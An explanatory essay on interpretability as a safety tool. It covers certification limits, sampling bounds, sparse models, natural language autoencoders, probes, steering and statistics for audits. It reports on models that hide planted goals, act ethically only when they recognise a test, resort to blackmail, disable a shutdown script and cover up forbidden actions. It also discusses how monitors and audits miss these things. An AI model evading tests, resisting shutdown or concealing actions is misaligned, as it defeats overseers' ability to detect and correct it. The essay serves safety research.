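Something closer to a certificate exists for parts of GPT-2, a much larger model with about 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) accept a sparse autoencoder's entries as the features and try to prove an upper limit on its reconstruction error under attack. They let any word in a sentence change to a synonym and enclose the resulting activations in a continuous region. A verifier, a program that proves facts about neural networks, then calculates an error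 limit that holds everywhere in the region. In one early layer, the typical limit was below 1 for each of the 768 numbers in an activation vector, but replacing words with synonyms can change GPT-2's own activations by about as much. Later layers had larger errors.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the limit by about 90% in the layer they tested by retraining the autoencoder with the verifier in mind. But they could still prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the words changed. This is partly because replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. They haven't yet linked the results for separate layers into a proof about the whole model. To do so, they would have to show that every output of one layer falls within the region they checked for the next, and at layer 6 their region is about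 five times too small. They also warn that an autoencoder can be faithful and still have no feature for something unsafe.

### Inferring safety from a clean sample

A team could instead run the model on a great deal of text and count how often something bad happens. If an event has probability $p$ on each token and the tokens are independent, the chance of seeing no instance in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one for which this chance is 5%:

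$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After $N$ clean tokens, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/N$. For 8 billion tokens, the limit is 3.75 in 10 billion, which still allows about 375 instances in a trillion tokens. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would require 3 trillion clean tokens.

This method requires a definition of the event to look for instead of a definition of a feature. The event might be a harmful output, or a moment when the unexplained part of the model has an unusually large effect. The method works on a model of any size because nobody has to understand the model, but the team must be able to detect the event. If its detector catches only half of all instances, the limit doubles, and the team may have no way to measure the detector's catch rate for an event it has never seen.

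Tokens from the same text aren't independent either. If 8 billion tokens come from 8 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, treating the documents as the sample is safer. The team can then say that fewer than 3.75 documents in 10 million contain the event. A trillion new tokens would make up a billion documents, so about 375 of them could contain the event, perhaps many times each.

The calculation also assumes that the model will receive the same kinds of text in use as it did in the sample. A planted trigger phrase breaks this assumption. If the phrase is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that another five random tokens match it is about one in $3\times10^{23}$. The team would almost certainly never see the phrase in its sample, even though the attacker can type it every time. The assumption can also fail without an attacker, for example when a company first gives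 the model access to its bank account.

A circuit that reproduces a model's output on sampled inputs can fail to do so when those inputs change slightly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in small image classifiers and accepted those that agreed with the full network on sampled images. They then checked whether each circuit still agreed for every small change to those images. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset.

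Hadad and colleagues solved this by feeding the same input to the circuit and the full network and having a verifier prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. All the circuits they found this way passed, and they were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from about 13 neurons to 16, and the time to find one rose from a third of a second to about ten minutes. The proof covers all the infinitely many images close to the sampled ones, which sampling can't do. It doesn't cover images unlike any in the sample, and the researchers acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle the most advanced models.

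### Building a model that is easier to list

The unexplained part might be small if developers trained models without superposition, as Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach at OpenAI, training transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for one concept to be spread over many neurons.

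Gao and colleagues defined their units as individual neurons and the individual channels through which the model reads, writes and moves information. The connections between units are the nonzero weights. Anyone with the architecture and the weights can list every unit and connection. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model good at the task. They removed each unit by fixing it at its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

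One circuit closes a string of text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and their test confirmed it. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues used the mechanism to predict a failure on unfamiliar inputs before observing it, which is the sort of knowledge a certificate needs.

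But the circuits explain only certain tasks. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An inspector would need to know what the other 32 connections do on every other kind of text.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer people can explain across all the text it was trained for. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They accepted the rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75% of the damage on new text, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably,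 compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model. That still leaves about 85% without a reliable rule. Some of those weights have almost no effect on ordinary text, but even among the weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed.

The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. A company might use this to study one important behavior of an existing model, such as refusing requests, but an explanation of the sparse copy would apply to the original only as far as the translation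 was accurate.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao nevertheless argued that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. He compares this to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements and guessing. Developers who know why a safety method works are also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He accepts that "full understanding" has no watertight definition, but doesn't think this holds the field back, because every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. His next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

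This is a good reply for research, since physicists made progress on heat long before they could define it properly. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. That means examining the whole model, or at least limiting what the rest of it can do. The commenter added that heuristic arguments are also difficult in practice, partly because other parts of a model can compensate when one part is disabled. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem: an explained mechanism may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour. An inspector who disabled the known route to a harmful output might leave another one working.

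### Explaining how features are made

In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023), the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey suggested a way to avoid listing features. Large models might combine features into exponentially many others, so Sharkey proposed studying the mechanism that constructs them, much as someone can understand multiplication without memorising every product.

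This is easier with a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of numbers instead of using a function such as ReLU. The neurons in Qwen3-32B would be bilinear without their SiLU function. If the incoming vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ with strengths $c_i$, a bilinear neuron with weights $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ has the activation

$$a = (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{f}_i)(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{f}_j).$$

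Every term involves at most two directions, and the weights determine how much each pair contributes. With ReLU, the effect of a pair can depend on everything else that is active, because the other active directions help determine whether the total is above or below zero. In the coloured-shapes example, a bilinear neuron with $\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{s}$ multiplies the amount of red by the amount of square. An inspector could tell from the weights that it detects red squares, even if no red square had appeared in testing.

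The layer's multiplication rule thus replaces the list of features. One can write the rule for any choice of directions, so it doesn't depend on which directions are the true features, though people still need some directions they can interpret to understand what the rule does. Stacking layers makes the rule much more complicated. Two bilinear layers can combine four directions, three can combine eight, and twenty can combine $2^{20}$, or about a million. Sharkey's note supplied the mathematics but no safety guarantee. Pearce and colleagues, including Sharkey, later used bilinear layers to find circuits in small language models from the weights alone.

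### Estimating the risk without reading the features

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, wants explanations that no person would have to read. One algorithm would find structure in a model's weights, and another would use that structure to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to reduce that estimate. Mike Winer, who described the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes this approach can reveal rare dangers that never appear in any sample.

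Suppose a model causes a disaster only when two conditions both hold, and each holds on one input in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, both hold on one input in 10 billion, so a tester would need to run about 10 billion inputs to expect a single case. Someone who could work out each probability from the model's weights, and see why the conditions are independent, would only need to multiply the two probabilities.

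ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. In Winer's example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, so it gives an estimate of $40/1{,}000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the scores should balance out and that one number's score gives no information about another's. It therefore counts the unchecked numbers as adding up to zero, which gives an estimate of $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004.

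The mechanistic estimate is far better if the argument is right, but it could be badly wrong otherwise. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out, but Winer describes their independence as unproven. ARC hopes that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure explains the failure and an algorithm can take it into account. These estimates lack the certainty of a proof, but they avoid the accumulation of worst cases that weakened the compact proofs, because errors can be treated as independent until there is evidence that they aren't.

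Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around beating random sampling, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate some quantity, a mechanistic method can do at least as well for the same effort. ARC's best results so far are for simple feed-forward networks with random weights. Given the weights, its algorithm estimates a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, by calculating how the statistics of the inputs change from layer to layer. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods for these networks.

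A trained model is much harder, because training creates structure that random networks lack. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying and using such structure. A developer or a model might also hide the structure so well that nobody could recover it from the finished weights, so ARC plans to record it as training creates it. Inputs are another difficulty, because nobody can calculate from a model's weights what people will ask it. Winer thinks sampling inputs is acceptable because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool us, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers do choose their inputs to make a model fail.

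ARC's approach doesn't require a definition of "feature", but it does require a definition of "mechanistic", and Winer admits that ARC doesn't have a clear one. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could lead to a formal definition, because it would judge an explanation by how much it improves an estimate. This would be easier to test than a definition based on what people find meaningful. Winer adds that ARC would need to break a model into parts that are harmless separately and can't combine to do harm, which is stricter than requiring a correct label for each part.

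In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director, who rejoined the organisation in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The director thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the model was. The director puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

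## Which safety uses of interpretability work with an incomplete list?

Interpretability can make a model safer without certifying anything. Researchers use it to find out why a model misbehaves, detect known dangers, change the model's behaviour, and compare two versions of a model. They can check this work against the model's behaviour or its training data, so they don't first have to agree on what a feature is. A list with missing or mislabelled entries can help with all of these tasks, though it causes different problems in each.

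### Finding a hidden problem

An auditor looking for a problem needs only one confirmed example to show that the model has one. If the list of features is incomplete, the auditor may miss the problem, but any problem the auditor confirms is still real. If the list divides one concept into eleven entries, any of them can lead the auditor to the problem. A wrong label can waste the auditor's time, but a follow-up experiment should reveal the mistake.

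Researchers can measure how well auditors find problems in a model by using a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately planted problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and had other researchers try to discover it. The organisers knew the goal, so they could judge success without defining a feature.

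In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same task. The model organism was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models (models that score answers during training). Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, but others weren't, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, and not just notice the habits.

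Some agents had a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, which didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Agents in an earlier study had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder trained on ordinary text therefore lacked the feature that mattered most, and the auditors could have fixed this only by knowing which documents to include.

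Other agents had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary English instead of choosing from a fixed list. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average value of

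$$\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|_2^2, \qquad\text{where } z \text{ is written by } V \text{ from } \mathbf{h}.$$

A description that lets $R$ rebuild the vector must contain much of the vector's information. But this loss would also reward the two copies for using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on readable summaries written by another Claude model. They later checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

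Agents with an NLA found the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents either, but the NLA began as a copy of the model organism, so it started with some information about them. Its reconstructions captured only 60–80% of the variance in the activations. By that measure it was no more complete than the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it could express an idea that the sparse autoencoder had no entry for.

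The advantage was limited. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found. Agents that could search only the early training documents, where the fictional paper was, often found it almost immediately and didn't need an NLA.

Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

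NLA descriptions can also contain false claims. One NLA's description of a text about Korean history included a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can still use NLAs by treating each description as a lead to check. The Russian hypothesis, for example, was convincing because of the faulty training examples, which anyone with access could read.

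### Detecting a known danger

A detector checks whether a particular text, or a particular moment in a model's computation, involves a danger that researchers have already identified. The usual tool is a linear probe, which raises an alarm if $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ exceeds a threshold, where $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation vector and $\mathbf{w}$ is a learned vector. Researchers learn $\mathbf{w}$ from examples labelled as dangerous or harmless, then count the probe's catches and false alarms on new examples. They don't need to list the model's other features to do this.

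Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their interpretability team was mostly wrong to expect probes built from a few interpretable dictionary entries to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary probes. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that in its experience sparse autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what they were looking for, but did worse than simple probes and steering vectors when they knew.

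Split features may be part of the reason. If forged invoices have their own dictionary entry, a detector that relies on the general entry for deception will miss them. A probe can learn to catch them from a few labelled forgeries, regardless of how the dictionary divides deception.

Researchers can use neurons to build a detector without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap, whose companion study found neurons fairly readable, selected neurons by the texts that activate them and by what they add to the model's output. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore be useful for detecting a new danger before anyone has collected examples of it.

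Probes need a definition of the danger, but not of a feature. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes require well-defined concepts and carefully chosen data, and that they detect correlations rather than causes. A deception probe trained on false statements about geography may learn to detect falsehood, and would then miss a salesman's misleading but true statement. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still fail on a model that deceives strategically.

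A detector is harder to test when nobody can label the examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know when Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, even if it didn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response, read the NLA's descriptions of them, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

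Nobody can observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking about tests and fell when they steered it the other way. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the test questions to look more realistic. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something about the model's suspicion, but it doesn't show how much suspicion goes undetected. On one test involving blackmail, the NLA flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own words did, because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage in which the model voiced its suspicion.

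A detector can make many mistakes and still be useful if something else checks the conversations it flags. Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a probe flags 8 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. That is about 10,000 false alarms, far too many for a company to act on directly, but a slower method can now be run on about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. NLAs, which take too much compute to run on every token, could be that slower method.

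### Changing what a model does

Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They can do this with an incomplete list of features and without being sure what the vector represents, because they can measure the effect by counting how many responses change. An imprecise vector may have side effects, so they also have to test whether the model still behaves normally in other ways.

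The best-known safety example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Nanda, Engels and colleagues tell it, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers therefore took two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and computed the difference between the activations:

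$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{test}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{user}}.$$

They then subtracted a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ from the model's activations during the tests. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model. People had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, partly hoping to find cleaner directions for concepts, but here the autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream steer models about as well as trained methods do.

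Researchers who steer a model have to make sure that they haven't caused the misbehaviour themselves. A large enough change to the activations could damage any model, which might then do something harmful for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers commonly check for this by comparing the result with the effect of a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so in a toy experiment in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The team edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit into a vector, and added it to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and random vectors had less effect. The behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

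### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Companies usually adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. An auditor can then study just what the fine-tuning changed. This is much easier than understanding the whole model, because the auditor can ignore whatever stayed the same, even if no one has explained it.

Neurons suit this purpose because each one keeps its position in the network through fine-tuning, whereas two separately trained dictionaries may not match. To find the neurons behind a trained behaviour, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned model organisms with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the model organisms had hidden triggers. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model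 picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Fine-tuning tended to reuse the neurons' existing functions, so an auditor may still be able to use labels made for the original model.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked such a model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

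Comparing two versions of a model doesn't reveal dangers that both share. It is most useful when an auditor already has good reason to trust the original model, for example when checking whether a supplier has tampered with it.

### Why two leading laboratories changed course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They gave several reasons. Dictionaries still had a large reconstruction error that showed no sign of disappearing, and existing techniques struggled with models that reason at length and use tools. Models also now did things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests or resisting being shut down.

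The team was also dissatisfied with how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a slightly lower error allowed researchers to do. The team now recommends choosing a task with a checkable result, such as discovering a planted goal, and trying the simplest methods first.

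Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of maths problems. The team used the simplest method, reading its written reasoning, and suspected that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues still regard full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several. Nanda's own view may be more pessimistic. In September 2025, three months before the team's announcement, Robert Wiblin introduced a podcast interview with Nanda by reporting Nanda's warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

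Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being enough, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

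Lindsey says that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is turning out to be practical. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

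### Dangers that nobody looked for

None of these uses can rule out a danger that nobody thought of, because a probe requires a description or examples of what it should detect, and steering requires a chosen direction. Finding such dangers was one of the main reasons researchers wanted a complete list in 2022.

NLAs and sparse autoencoders partly answer this objection, because researchers can read their output without deciding in advance what to look for. Nobody at Anthropic would have thought to ask whether Opus 4.6 had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian. But finding one surprise doesn't show that there are no others. An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to state the trigger, even when other techniques can detect it. Running an NLA on every token also becomes impractical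 beyond about ten thousand tokens, and audits often involve much longer transcripts.

In a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that the difficulty is more fundamental. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but to prove that it has no circuits for deception, they would have to know that they hadn't "just miss[ed]" one. Nanda doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other method, so he isn't arguing for abandoning interpretability in favour of something more reliable.

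In an earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that if researchers can explain less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance, their explanation may describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever makes GPT-4 more dangerous than GPT-3.5 could then lie entirely in the unexplained part. The reply was that most of the difference between the models probably comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, so an incomplete explanation might still include them. A participant was nevertheless pessimistic about enumerative safety, which would need to meet something like a 99.9% standard.

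Nanda's alternative is to combine many imperfect checks. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, all three miss a dangerous model with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or less than 1%. But suppose 10% of dangerous models can fool every check. For each check still to miss 20% overall, it must miss about 11% of the others, and the chance that all three fail is

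$$0.1 + 0.9\times 0.11^3 \approx 0.10.$$

Adding more checks of the same kind would do little to catch a model that passes them all for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested can pass every behavioural test. Interpretability is useful even if it is no more accurate than the other checks, provided that it fails on different models. Monitoring activations might catch a model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

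### When does finding nothing count as evidence?

A clean test result can easily be mistaken for a certificate of safety. Anthropic's first result for Sonnet 4.5 was that the model misbehaved in 0% of tests, which meant that the tests no longer worked on this model. A report of the 0% figure would have been true, but a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean that the model was safe.

Interpretability can produce the same kind of false reassurance. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found several steering vectors that stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning tests but didn't cause it to resort to blackmail. If they had tried only those vectors, they might have concluded that recognising tests made no difference to its behaviour. In the auditing game, the successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature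 for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the idea behind them. Auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

To judge a clean audit, one needs to know its detection rate $d$, the probability that it finds a problem if there is one. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that the auditors never report a goal that isn't there. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has one anyway is

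$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}.$$

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit | Planted problems that auditors must find, without a miss, to establish this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | none |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 29 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 2,995 |

The last column gives the number of successes in a row needed for 95% confidence that the true rate is at least the stated rate. For example, an auditor with a 90% detection rate would find 29 planted problems in a row less than 5% of the time.

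So an audit that catches half of all hidden goals is only weak evidence of safety, because a clean result roughly halves the risk. A catch rate of 91% would bring the risk below 1%, and a rate just over 99% would bring it below 0.1%. Auditors could realistically demonstrate the 91% rate by planting a few dozen problems, but the higher rate would require several hundred. A company that was more suspicious of its model at the start would need a higher catch rate to reach the same level of risk.

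The planted problems also have to differ. Running an audit 299 times on the same model organism could establish how often it finds that one hidden goal, but not how often it finds hidden goals in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their agents on a single model organism, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that they can find other kinds of misalignment.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. Researchers create them through deliberate and often brief training, whereas a goal that arose by accident over a long training run might be spread through the network differently. A model that recognised the audit and adjusted its behaviour would be harder to catch than any of the models used to measure the detection rate. Auditors can include some models trained to evade detection, but they can plant only the kinds of problem they have thought of.
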